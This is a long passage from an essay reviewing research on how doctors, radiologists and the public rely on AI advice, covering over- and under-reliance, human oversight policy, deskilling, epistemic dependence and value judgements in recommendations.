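When the AI went second, its analysis was not independent of the doctor's. The designers had instructed it to assess the case before considering the doctor's answers, but the doctors pasted both in together. In a sample of cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI had not received a doctor's answers. The doctors may have taken this agreement as confirmation when the AI had partly repeated what they had told it.

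Everett and colleagues used the same cases as an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and others. In that trial, doctors with an ordinary chat model did not improve significantly, although the model alone had a median score of 92%. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement in their own trial to its collaborative design, but fewer of their doctors were new to generative AI: 8% had never used it before, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

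### When the person has to describe the problem

Members of the public did much worse than these doctors. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a sudden and very severe headache on a night out. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three chat models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group who could use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

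When given the full descriptions, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people who used the models, and identified relevant conditions more often.

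The models' advantage disappeared at two points in the conversations. First, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, participants failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final lists, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than choosing from those suggestions at random.

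Over-reliance cannot explain this, since people who copied everything the models suggested would have named a relevant condition about twice as often. Under-reliance is not the whole explanation either, because much of the loss occurred before the model had given any advice. The three-condition comparison is also less straightforward here than it was for the doctors, who pasted complete cases into the AI. A patient at home has no such description and must notice her symptoms and decide which to mention, so "the model alone" is not really an option for her. The models achieved the 94.9% with a doctor's description of her illness, so it doesn't show how she would do by deferring to them.

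Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. Current models are much stronger and might ask for missing symptoms, as a doctor does. But the researchers also ran the experiment with language models playing the patients, and these simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. A developer who tested a new model only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it would serve real ones.

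### Following too readily and not enough

The clearest evidence of over-reliance comes from experiments with puzzles. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people took an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. A typical question on such tests asks for the price of a ball if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers controlled whether its answers were right.

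Good advice raised people's scores, and bad advice lowered them below the scores of people without an assistant. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, participants accepted wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, where people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and let it override their intuition and reasoning. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review that summarises the experiments, reports that consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to wrong answers.

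These participants missed errors that they could have caught, since anyone can check the price of the ball in a few seconds by adding the two prices. They did not depend on the assistant as a patient depends on a doctor. This weakens a defence that a supporter of the authority model could offer, that they behaved sensibly because chat models are usually right about such puzzles and the researchers had planted the errors. The participants' higher confidence is a further problem, because a person who feels sure has less reason to check or to ask anyone else.

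AI advice also seems to make people less willing to admit that they do not know something. In the experiments reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), this happened even when the advice was wrong and people had a financial reason to be accurate. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was almost always wrong, so the effect may differ with a reliable system. Keren argues that someone who cares about avoiding error should sometimes suspend judgement rather than follow an expert, but people may find this harder once a machine has given them an answer.

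Radiologists in a randomised study gave an AI model's output less weight than it deserved. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a talk about the study by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, whose team calls this mistake automation neglect. The model read chest X-rays more accurately than 78% of the 227 radiologists on one measure and 90% on another, but giving them its output did not improve their accuracy on average.

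Specialists may resist advice more than puzzle-solvers because they have formed their own view and have a professional reputation at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* also suggests that the stakes help determine whether AI advice replaces a person's judgement or only informs it. But the experiments differed in too many ways to attribute the contrast to any one cause. A general instruction to trust AI more, or less, would help one group and harm the other. It could even help the same radiologist in some cases and harm them in others, since in Rajpurkar's study AI output helped most when the clinician was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was uncertain.

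Rajpurkar therefore proposes dividing the work. The AI would read the cases on which it is confident, clinicians would read the others, and they would see its output only when they were unsure. A numerical example shows how this could achieve complementarity. Suppose that software is confident about 700 of 1,000 scans and reads 97% of those correctly, but only 65% of the other 300. A radiologist reads 80% of both kinds correctly:

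- radiologist alone: 800 correct
- software alone: 679 + 195 = 874 correct
- software for the 700, radiologist for the 300: 679 + 240 = 919 correct

The combination does better than either the radiologist or the software alone, although nobody has weighed one verdict against another. The gain depends on the software's confidence being a reliable sign of its accuracy. However, the radiologist no longer makes the decisive judgement on the 700 scans, because she never sees them. On dividing tasks more generally, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments before mid-2023 that assigned separate parts of a task to person and machine in advance, too few to support a conclusion. In their 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better relative to the stronger party than those without, though this is a correlation and may reflect other features of the experiments.

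### Whom people trust

People's stated views of AI predict only a little of how much authority they would grant it. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy, more than 60% of them under 26, between late 2022 and early 2024. They coined "algority" for a person's tendency to grant algorithms the kind of authority they might otherwise grant human experts. They asked, for example, whether respondents would rather be tried by a judge, a jury or an AI for a crime they had not committed, and whether they would follow a navigation system or a friend's directions to the friend's own house.

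Respondents who trusted automation more were more willing to defer to AI on most of these questions, but the correlations were weak (0.15 to 0.26), and the largest accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. Respondents who attached more importance to respect for authority were slightly less willing to have an AI judge a criminal case. These were all imagined choices, and people who say they would want a human judge might still accept a chat model's answer to a puzzle.

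Yang and Ma, in *Towards a typology of epistemic relationships in human–AI interaction*, interviewed 31 academics about how they use AI in research and teaching. They distinguish five relationships: epistemic abstention, instrumental reliance, contingent delegation, co-agency collaboration and authority displacement. Co-agency collaboration resembles the partner model, and authority displacement resembles an extreme form of the authority model. Yang and Ma stress that these relationships depend on what a person is doing with the AI, so one academic may have several. The interviews can show the variety of relationships, but not how common each one is or which leads to better decisions.

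Patients usually deal with an expert who uses AI, not with the AI itself. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, studied this relationship with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course. The adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, or an AI assistant caught it, either automatically or after the adviser asked it to check. Every participant ended up with a correct timetable.

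Participants trusted the adviser less after a mistake and were less willing to consult them again. But they did not trust the AI more for catching the mistake, and it made no significant difference whether the AI had stepped in by itself. The AI never made a mistake in these scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whom people would blame if it did. The study was also a little too small to rule out modest effects.

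If patients react in the same way, a radiologist loses their trust whenever her software visibly corrects her, even though the correction protects the patient. This gives her another reason to look at the output before she commits to a judgement, the behaviour Kempt and colleagues foresaw.

### Whether human oversight legitimises flawed systems

Laws often require a person to oversee an automated system and allow that person to overrule it. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such rules can do harm because people are generally unable to perform the oversight expected of them. In his view, the rules therefore make flawed algorithms seem acceptable without correcting their flaws, since officials can answer any objection by pointing to the human in charge. He proposes instead that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm,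 that it suits the decision and that evidence supports their planned form of oversight.

Several of the experiments support his first step. Participants accepted most of the AI's wrong answers to Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and people who checked hotel reviews made the software's results worse. The radiologists in Rajpurkar's study had the opposite problem. They neglected good outputs as well as bad ones, so they would not have made good overseers either.

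Other results show that people do catch errors. The people who classified birds corrected many of the software's mistakes, raising accuracy from its 73% to 90%. Some of Bean and colleagues' participants steered a conversation away from a model's error despite having no medical training. One apparently withheld a symptom and later used it to test the conditions the model had suggested. Even in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people rejected about a fifth of the wrong answers.

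These successes show that human oversight can work, but Green's argument depends only on the claim that a rule cannot assume it will. The evidence supports that claim, because results vary so much with the task and the people. It also suggests that overseers add most when they are better at the task than the system, as the people who classified birds were. But organisations often adopt a system because it outperforms their staff, and then appoint the same staff to oversee it.

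The second step, about legitimacy, has less experimental support. Kim and colleagues found that people's trust rose and fell with the adviser's performance even when an AI had shaped the result, which suggests that a visible human can draw attention away from the machine. But they measured trust, not blame, and no participant had to decide whether the system was acceptable. Green's argument also doesn't justify removing the overseer. Removing the one person who catches a fifth of a flawed algorithm's errors could make matters worse, unless she also turns a larger number of correct results into errors.

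Green's demand for evidence is therefore the most useful part of his argument. An agency could meet it with a trial that included all three conditions. If the staff made the system less accurate, the agency would know that their presence did not protect against ordinary errors, but it would still know little about the worst ones.

### Rare and costly mistakes

Average accuracy counts all errors equally. In Bean and colleagues' study, when the right answer was to call an ambulance, choosing to stay at home counted as one error, and so did choosing to go to an emergency department by other means. Two people sent the models very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Following the second piece of advice could be fatal, but one such error would hardly change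 an average over 2,400 responses.

A workflow can therefore have the better average and still do more harm. Suppose that a hospital compares two ways of sorting 10,000 patients, and counts one missed emergency as being as bad as 100 minor errors:

| | Minor errors | Missed emergencies | Accuracy | Total harm, in minor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse decides with the system's advice | 800 | 10 | 91.9% | 1,800 |
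| System alone | 500 | 30 | 94.7% | 3,500 |

By the measure that most experiments use, the nurse made the results worse. She made 300 more minor errors but prevented 20 missed emergencies, which mattered far more. The negative averages in the two meta-analyses could reflect many cases like hers. They could equally reflect the opposite, where people correct small errors but miss dangerous ones because they almost never see any. Researchers would have to record how severe each error was to find out which is more common.

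They would also need many more cases. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors' scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw the AI's second opinion and fell in 12, usually by one point. Everett and colleagues acknowledge that judging safety would require knowing how often such declines occur and how likely they are to harm a patient, but a point lost on a written case doesn't show either.

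Even a trial with no disasters provides limited reassurance. If a disaster has probability *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A trial of 254 cases without a disaster, the number of cases Everett and colleagues analysed, could therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1.2%, or one in 85. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a disaster. Their 254 cases also came from six patient descriptions, so a dangerous condition that none of the six patients had could not have appeared, however many doctors took part.

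A hospital could learn more about such mistakes by slipping old scans of rare, aggressive cancers that the software had missed into the radiologists' usual work, showing the software's "normal" tag with each, and counting how many cancers the radiologists caught. It would need to avoid telling them which scans were tests, since people who expect an error look harder for it. The result would apply only to the kinds of mistake the hospital had thought to include.

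## Dependence on machines and the agency of the person who relies on them

A radiologist can catch her software's mistakes only if she can still read a mammogram well without it. Years of relying on the software might weaken that ability or make her less inclined to use it. But everyone relies on others for most of what they know, and doing so is often rational.

### Why it can be rational to rely on others

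The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in a 1985 article. He argued that a person can have good reason to believe a claim because she has good reason to believe that somebody else has good evidence for it, even if she never sees the evidence and couldn't assess it if she did. If the other person's training makes him much more likely to be right, she would probably end up with worse beliefs by working the question out for herself, so it is more rational to rely on him.

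The radiologist already relies on work she can't verify herself, such as the physicists' calibration of the X-ray machine and the pathologists' examination of biopsies. If she used only what she could verify, she would need training in several other fields before she could read a scan.

As Koskinen explains, Hardwig made a similar point about research teams, where often no member can vouch for the whole result. Either only the team knows the result, or each member knows it even though trust in colleagues replaces part of her evidence. In 1991, Hardwig called the trustworthiness of the members of such communities "the ultimate foundation for much of our knowledge".

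The argument holds only if the person has good grounds for thinking her source is reliable and somebody has examined the evidence. If everyone believes a claim only because someone else does, nobody has a good reason to believe it.

### Dependence, agency and autonomy

Depending on a source is different from losing agency or autonomy, although people often run the three together. Epistemic dependence concerns only what evidence a person has or can assess. Her epistemic agency is her active control over how she forms, checks and revises her beliefs. Her autonomy is her ability to govern herself, by deciding what to believe and do according to her own aims and standards. She can lose one of these and keep the others:

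| | Dependent? | In control of her beliefs? | Self-governing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient checks a surgeon's record and gets a second opinion before she believes his diagnosis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A radiologist could re-examine every flagged scan but accepts the alerts from habit | Only by choice | Hardly | Yes |
| A radiologist reads every scan carefully, but her manager punishes her for rejecting alerts | No | Yes | No |

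The remedies differ too. Training might help the radiologist who accepts alerts from habit, but the one with the punitive manager needs to work under someone else.

### Whether deferring reduces agency

The philosopher Catherine Elgin's account of agency suggests that people lose some of it when they defer to a machine. As Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) summarise her view in *Althea*, a responsible judge must be the source of her own judgements. If she merely receives a conclusion from a system, the system has replaced her agency rather than supported it, even if the conclusion is correct.

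Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, is more concerned with how people change their minds. He borrows the example of Claire, who grew up believing that white people like her are superior and then learns that no scientific evidence supports this. He describes three ways AI could make it harder for her to give up the belief. A propagandist could use AI to target her with racist material. Search engines and social media could leave her in an epistemic bubble, where she seldom encounters opposing views. AI could also make correlations the easiest kind of knowledge to come by, so that she learns of a link between skin colour and success in her society but not what causes it. Claire would still be free to change her mind. Coeckelbergh compares her to a shopper in a supermarket whose layout steers people towards certain products but leaves them free to buy others.

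Claire's case is a thought experiment, so it can't show how often AI has these effects. It also fits social media better than screening software, which doesn't control what a radiologist reads about cancer. The worry about correlations does apply to the radiologist, because the software classes a scan as suspicious based on how statistically similar it is to earlier scans, and she might get used to this and stop asking what the shadow is. But AI can also help people revise their beliefs. The German alert appears only when the radiologist has judged a scan normal, and gives her a reason to look again.

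Zagzebski's account of authority supports the opposite view, since it treats a conscientious choice to trust a better source as a form of self-government.

These accounts can be tested on two radiologists, Hanna and Lena, who each get a software alert on the same scan. Both look again, still see nothing and accept the alert, and the patient turns out to have cancer. Hanna accepts it because she has studied the software's record at her clinic and found that it is usually right when she disagrees with it, while Lena does so because she always accepts alerts.

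Hanna and Lena both took the judgement that the scan is suspicious from the software, so neither meets Elgin's requirement if it applies to that judgement. But applying it there misses an important difference between them. Hanna, unlike Lena, judged for herself that the software deserved to be believed, and on Zagzebski's account that is enough for her to have governed herself.

The difference between them would affect patients if the software changed. Suppose each of them disagrees with it on 100 scans a year and follows it every time, and it is right about 70 of those scans. Then an update makes it right about only 30. Hanna compares its verdicts with the outcomes after every 20 disagreements. Over the next 100, she follows it on the first 20 and gets 6 right, then returns to her own readings and gets 56 of the other 80 right, for a total of 62. Lena, who keeps following it, gets 30 right.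 Control over one's beliefs includes being able to notice when they need to change, and no one could tell from the single scan they both got right which of them had that control.

Habit does not always mean a loss of agency, since nobody can check every source every day. Lena's habit would be reasonable if she had examined the software's record in the past and would stop relying on it once she heard that it had got worse. Hanna kept control over whom to believe, but she also gave something up, because she had no view of her own on this scan that she could explain or defend.

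### Whether machines create a new kind of dependence

Hardwig wrote about dependence on people. Koskinen argues that opaque machines break the networks of trust that make such dependence acceptable in science. Scientists have long used instruments they do not understand. In her reconstruction of the standard view, this is acceptable if somebody else understands the instrument, takes responsibility for it and can be trusted. A biologist who cannot explain how her microscope works is depending on the engineers who built it.

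Koskinen's argument relies on the philosopher Paul Humphreys's distinction between opacity and essential opacity. A microscope may be opaque to a biologist only because she has not studied optics. A process is essentially opaque if people could never learn everything relevant about it, for example because it is too fast and complex for a human to follow. Koskinen thinks many AI systems are essentially opaque, even to their developers. If so, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for how these systems work, or for any value judgements that affect their results. Scientists who use such a system then cannot trust it, because it is not accountable, and nobody understands it well enough to be trusted in its place.

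In *Of Opaque Oracles*, Ortmann (2025) replies that this creates no new problem. His counterexample is AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures. Nobody can say everything it learned in training, but researchers can test its predictions. Ortmann argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it properly and the tests convincingly show that it is reliable in the context where it is used.

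Koskinen and Ortmann both think that scientists need to trust people. Koskinen wants someone who can vouch for how the system works, but Ortmann thinks it is enough if someone can vouch for its past performance.

Peters also replied to Koskinen, arguing in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem* (2024) that her conclusion does not follow. Koskinen answered that there was still no satisfactory account. She denied both that developers can be responsible for processing that is opaque to them and that tools for explaining AI can supply reasons others can assess. In a second reply, Peters defended both claims and added that some uncertainty about conclusions is inevitable even in research done entirely by people.

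Zakharova offers a different solution, which amounts to accepting the first of Hardwig's two options, that only the group knows. She argues that scientific knowledge is social, so no individual needs to have it. On her view, the principles that AlphaFold implicitly uses can count as scientific knowledge even if they are opaque to people, as long as they are properly integrated into the collective work of science.

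Ortmann's reply is convincing for systems that people use only under conditions researchers have tested. But understanding a system is useful when conditions change. An engineer who understands a microscope may be able to work out how it will behave in extreme heat, while researchers who know only an AI system's test results would have to test it again. Someone who depends on an opaque system therefore also depends on people to keep testing it.

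Human colleagues are also partly opaque, and Koskinen accepts that researchers do not fully understand their own thinking, so people and machines differ in opacity only by degree. Unlike a colleague, however, software cannot be accountable for its results, because it cannot give an assurance about them. A person who relies on it must get any such assurance from somebody else.

### What happens to skill

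In a survey of American health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses worried that they would lose skills by using AI. The best-known evidence that this happens comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software marked possible growths on the screen during the examination. From then on, the examination date determined whether it was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of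 examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After its introduction, with AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). That would mean finding adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examinations. Omer Ahmad of University College London, quoted by Scimex, called the study the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling.

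The table also matters for interpreting trials of the software. After AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in a larger share of patients with it than without it, but not in a larger share than before they started using it. Randomised trials have reported that AI raises the detection rate by an average of 8.1 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that part of this gain may come from worse performance in the comparison groups, if the doctors in them had grown used to AI.

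The doctors in the study may have searched less carefully because they had become used to waiting for the software to mark something, not because they had lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they are unlikely to have forgotten within a few months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used such software, and another on mammography in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. If the cause is inattention, doctors might recover more quickly than if they had lost the skill.

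The fall might also have had nothing to do with AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to examine patients from their waiting lists. They performed almost twice as many examinations in the second period, on a somewhat different mix of patients. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for every difference. The centre with the highest initial detection rate, 39.7%, had one of the larger falls, at 12.1 points. An unusually high rate tends to drop towards the average even if nothing else changes. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

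In a letter responding to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that what looks like deskilling may be "skill reallocation". If software reliably spots growths, doctors may practise spotting them less and concentrate on other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the software fails or misleads them. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. The study can't show whether the doctors got better at other tasks, because it mainly counted what they found. In their reply, the study's researchers described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real. A three-year study of doctors at another hospital found no sign of deskilling.

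### Whether people learn from the help they get

AI might cause experienced doctors to lose a skill, but it could also prevent people from acquiring one. Churina and colleagues tested this with Althea, a system that helps people check news claims. They divided 961 American participants into four groups. One group saw Althea's verdict with the supporting evidence. Another explored the evidence with Althea's guidance and gave their own judgement along the way. The third checked claims by themselves, and the fourth read unrelated news. About ten days later, participants judged five new claims without Althea.

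| | Accuracy straight after the task | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict with evidence | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Guided checking | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Checking by themselves | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Both kinds of help from Althea made people much more accurate at first. Ten days later, on claims they hadn't seen before, they did no better and not significantly worse than people who had read unrelated news. This is evidence that they failed to learn rather than that they lost a skill. Even on the claims they had already checked with Althea, their accuracy dropped to about 58%.

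The guided version is closer to the partner model, but it taught people no more than the verdict did, which is disappointing for that model. People who used it drew on more methods of checking, and still reported doing so ten days later, but they did not become more accurate. The study may not have tested guidance alone, though, because Churina and colleagues say in one place that the guided version gave no verdict and in another that it gave one after the user had reviewed the evidence.

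The success of the people who checked claims by themselves is harder to interpret. Churina and colleagues recruited them later and did not randomly assign people between this group and the others. Only 45.8% of them came back for the second test, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been the better fact-checkers. If those who dropped out would have averaged about 48% on the new claims, the whole group would have done no better than the news readers who returned. The people who checked by themselves could also use any tool they normally would, possibly including a chatbot, and nobody recorded what they used. They worked without Althea both times, while the people it had helped had to adapt to working without it.

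Churina and colleagues describe a smaller study by Rani and colleagues with a similar pattern. Conversations with a persuasive AI at first made the 67 participants better at checking news, but four weeks later the participants were significantly less accurate without it. Both studies were short, and neither gave people repeated practice without the system, which might have helped them learn. Still, they show that a user's improvement with the system is poor evidence of how she will perform without it.

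### What each model needs from people

The partner model works only if every user has enough skill to weigh the system's contribution. In the earlier example, a person raised accuracy from the system's 90% to 92% by making 40 overrides, 30 of them correct. If her skill declined until only 18 of those 40 were correct, accuracy would fall to 89.6%, slightly below the system's own. She would still have the same right to overrule the system and might feel just as confident doing so.

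Routine reliance could cause this kind of decline, so a clinic that adopts the partner model has to maintain its radiologists' skills as well as give them the final decision. The German alert helps because it appears after the radiologist has read the scan unaided, which gives her practice. But she may read less carefully if she knows that the software will warn her about anything she misses. Practice with the software switched off avoids this, though she may then miss cancers that the software would have found. Old scans with known outcomes would give her practice without that risk.

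Under the authority model, somebody still has to be good enough at the task to notice when the machine fails, even if the people who defer to it don't. Suppose that 10,000 women have mammograms, 60 of them have cancer, and a faulty update causes the software to miss 30 of those cancers. If radiologists read a random tenth of the scans unaided, their sample will include about three of the missed cancers. Radiologists who can detect 70% of cancers unaided will find about two of the three. If their skill has fallen to 40%, they will find about one, which their managers might put down to bad luck. Without any unaided readings, the clinic might not learn of the problem until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

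The authority model could therefore work with a small group of skilled auditors, whereas the partner model needs every user to be skilled. But if trainees learn mainly by accepting the software's verdicts, a health service could eventually run out of people skilled enough to audit it. The results from Althea make this a reasonable concern, although they come from members of the public who spent minutes on a task, not from doctors in years of training.

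### When everyone relies on the same systems

Hardwig's argument applies to one person at a time. Relying on a better source can be rational for each person and still make the group less accurate if everyone relies on the same source. Suppose that two radiologists read every scan, that each misses 20% of cancers, and that their errors are independent. Both will miss a given cancer only 4% of the time. Software that misses 10% of cancers is better than either of them, so each would do better alone by following it. The number of cancers that both readers would miss depends on how many of them do so:

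| Arrangement | Cancers missed out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Both read independently | 40 |
| Both follow the software | 100 |
| One follows the software and the other reads independently | 20 |

In practice, some cancers are hard for everyone to see, so the differences would be smaller. The example also leaves out false alarms. But it shows why a screening programme should protect the independence of at least one reader, even if the software is better than she is.

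The same problem can arise across a profession. If all doctors consult the same model, a patient's second opinion may simply repeat the first. A fault in a model that most doctors use could also affect patients everywhere at once, whereas one doctor's mistaken habit affects only that doctor's patients.

A widely used system can also influence which questions people study. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) examined records of 530,495 proteins to see how AlphaFold2 had changed research. For proteins that its usable predictions fully covered, researchers deposited 41% more experimental results in the Protein Data Bank, a shared archive of protein structures. Follow-up results on proteins that scientists had already studied rose by 64%. The program led to more experiments rather than replacing them, but it shifted researchers' attention towards proteins closer to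 existing knowledge. Even if each researcher made a sensible choice, the field may learn less about unfamiliar proteins than it otherwise would have.

Dependence on AI is growing among the general public too. According to Churina and colleagues, half of American adults now use an AI chatbot and a quarter use one every day, most commonly to search for information. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published American news articles. The paper comes from Google, which develops such systems. It warns that poorly aligned AI could erode people's cognitive skills, and that human experts might eventually stop reviewing what AI produces. Its proposals include "knowledge sanctuaries" to protect human resilience.

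These trends could undermine Hardwig's defence of dependence, which requires somebody to have examined the evidence. If a reporter relies on a chat model's answer, and a later model learns from the reporter's article, the article may look like independent support for that answer even though nobody has checked it. In breast screening, biopsies provide evidence that does not come from the software. Many questions that people ask chat models have no such check, so errors may go unnoticed unless some people still investigate those questions themselves.

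## Value judgements and responsibility for the decision

A biopsy can show whether screening software correctly flagged a cancer, but it cannot show whether recalling the patient was worth the worry it caused. A source can therefore have authority on the facts but not on what to do about them.

### From a probability to a recommendation

Decision theorists separate how likely an outcome is from how good or bad it would be by giving each possible outcome a probability and a numerical value, called a utility. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains how Pauker and Kassirer applied this to medicine. Their model gives the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat a patient if no further test is available.

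Call the probability of disease *p*, the harm of needless treatment *H*, and the harm of leaving the disease untreated *B*. If the doctor treats, the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × *H*, because the treatment may turn out to be needless. If she doesn't, it is *p* × *B*. Treating is better when *p* × *B* is larger than (1 − *p*) × *H*, which is the same as:

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

A doctor sees a patient with a 15% chance of disease. If needless treatment counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed disease as 9, the threshold for treatment is 1/10, or 10%, and she should treat. If a missed disease counts as only 3 units, the threshold is 1/4, or 25%, and she should not, even though the medical facts are the same.

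A system that outputs only "treat" or "don't treat" has already applied a threshold of this kind. Its developers may have chosen the weights deliberately, or the weights may have come from the past decisions in its training data. Either way, the doctor can't recover them from the output:

| Probability of disease | Harm of a missed disease (needless treatment = 1) | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
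| 15% | 9 | 10% | Treat |
| 15% | 3 | 25% | Don't treat |
| 40% | 3 | 25% | Treat |

A patient who thinks a missed disease is three times as bad as needless treatment should accept the "treat" recommendation in the last row and refuse the one in the first. She can't tell which she has received unless the system also gives the probability of disease. If it recommends treatment at 15%, she can work out that it weights a missed disease more than 85/15, or about 5.7, times as heavily as needless treatment, and say whether she agrees.

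Djulbegovic and colleagues add the patient's weighting to the model. A patient should take a drug that prevents repeat blood clots if her risk of another clot is above a threshold. That threshold is the risk of harm from the drug, divided by the share of clots it prevents, and multiplied by how bad she thinks that harm is compared with another clot. Suppose the drug prevents 80% of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients. The threshold is 2.5% for a patient who thinks a serious bleed is as bad as another clot, and 7.5% for one who thinks it is three times as bad. If both have a 5% risk of another clot, only the first should take the drug.

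### Values in the estimate and in the model

The probability can also involve value judgements. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Until 2021, guidelines recommended adjusting the result according to whether the patient was Black, because this brought the estimate closer to a more exact measurement. Hospitals objected that the adjustment could delay Black patients' access to transplants, and a national task force recommended a new equation without it. Choosing between the equations meant weighing accuracy against fairness.

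Even so, the separation is useful, because people who disagree about how to weigh the errors can often agree on how to check a probability. They can count how many patients with a predicted risk of 15% turn out to have the disease, but no such count can show that one of them has the right weights.

The weights are harder to find in chat models because the wording of a request can change them. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 the case of a 14-year-old boy who was short but had no known disorder, and asked about growth hormone treatment from the points of view of his doctor, his insurer and his parents. The boy's hormone level lay between the cut-off for normal used in the United States and the lower one used in many other countries, so even his diagnosis depended on where he lived. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025) reports a talk by Isaac Kohane, one of the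 researchers, about a case in which the model's clinical judgement changed with the framing while the facts stayed the same.

When nobody steers them, language models tend to favour the same option each time they are given the same case. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 cases with two medically reasonable options each, such as detaining a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. Each of 12 models answered every case ten times, and 25 physicians answered every case once. In 24 of the cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. But the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. The researchers also inferred how much weight each model and physician gave to the patient's wishes,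 the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. Most models' weights fell within the physicians' range.

Consistency is not a fault in itself. The study compared disagreement between physicians with variation within a model, and each physician might have been just as consistent if asked ten times. Chandak and colleagues raise a more serious worry about scale. If doctors split 55 to 45 on a dilemma, 1,000 patients who see different doctors will receive a mixture of recommendations, but if they all consult one model, they may all receive the same one. The mixture isn't ideal, since a patient gets her doctor's values by luck, but she can at least find another doctor who weighs things differently.

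### Bjerring and Busch's conflict

A doctor who follows a better source on the facts might still fail her patient. Bjerring and Busch (2021), in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that this will happen with opaque systems. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some AI systems will become more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than doctors.
2. A doctor who knows of such a source ought, other things being equal, to align her verdict with it.
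3. Many of these systems will be black boxes, so nobody will be able to explain why they gave a particular output.
4. Patient-centred care requires doctor and patient to share and understand the relevant information, so that the patient can make an informed choice.

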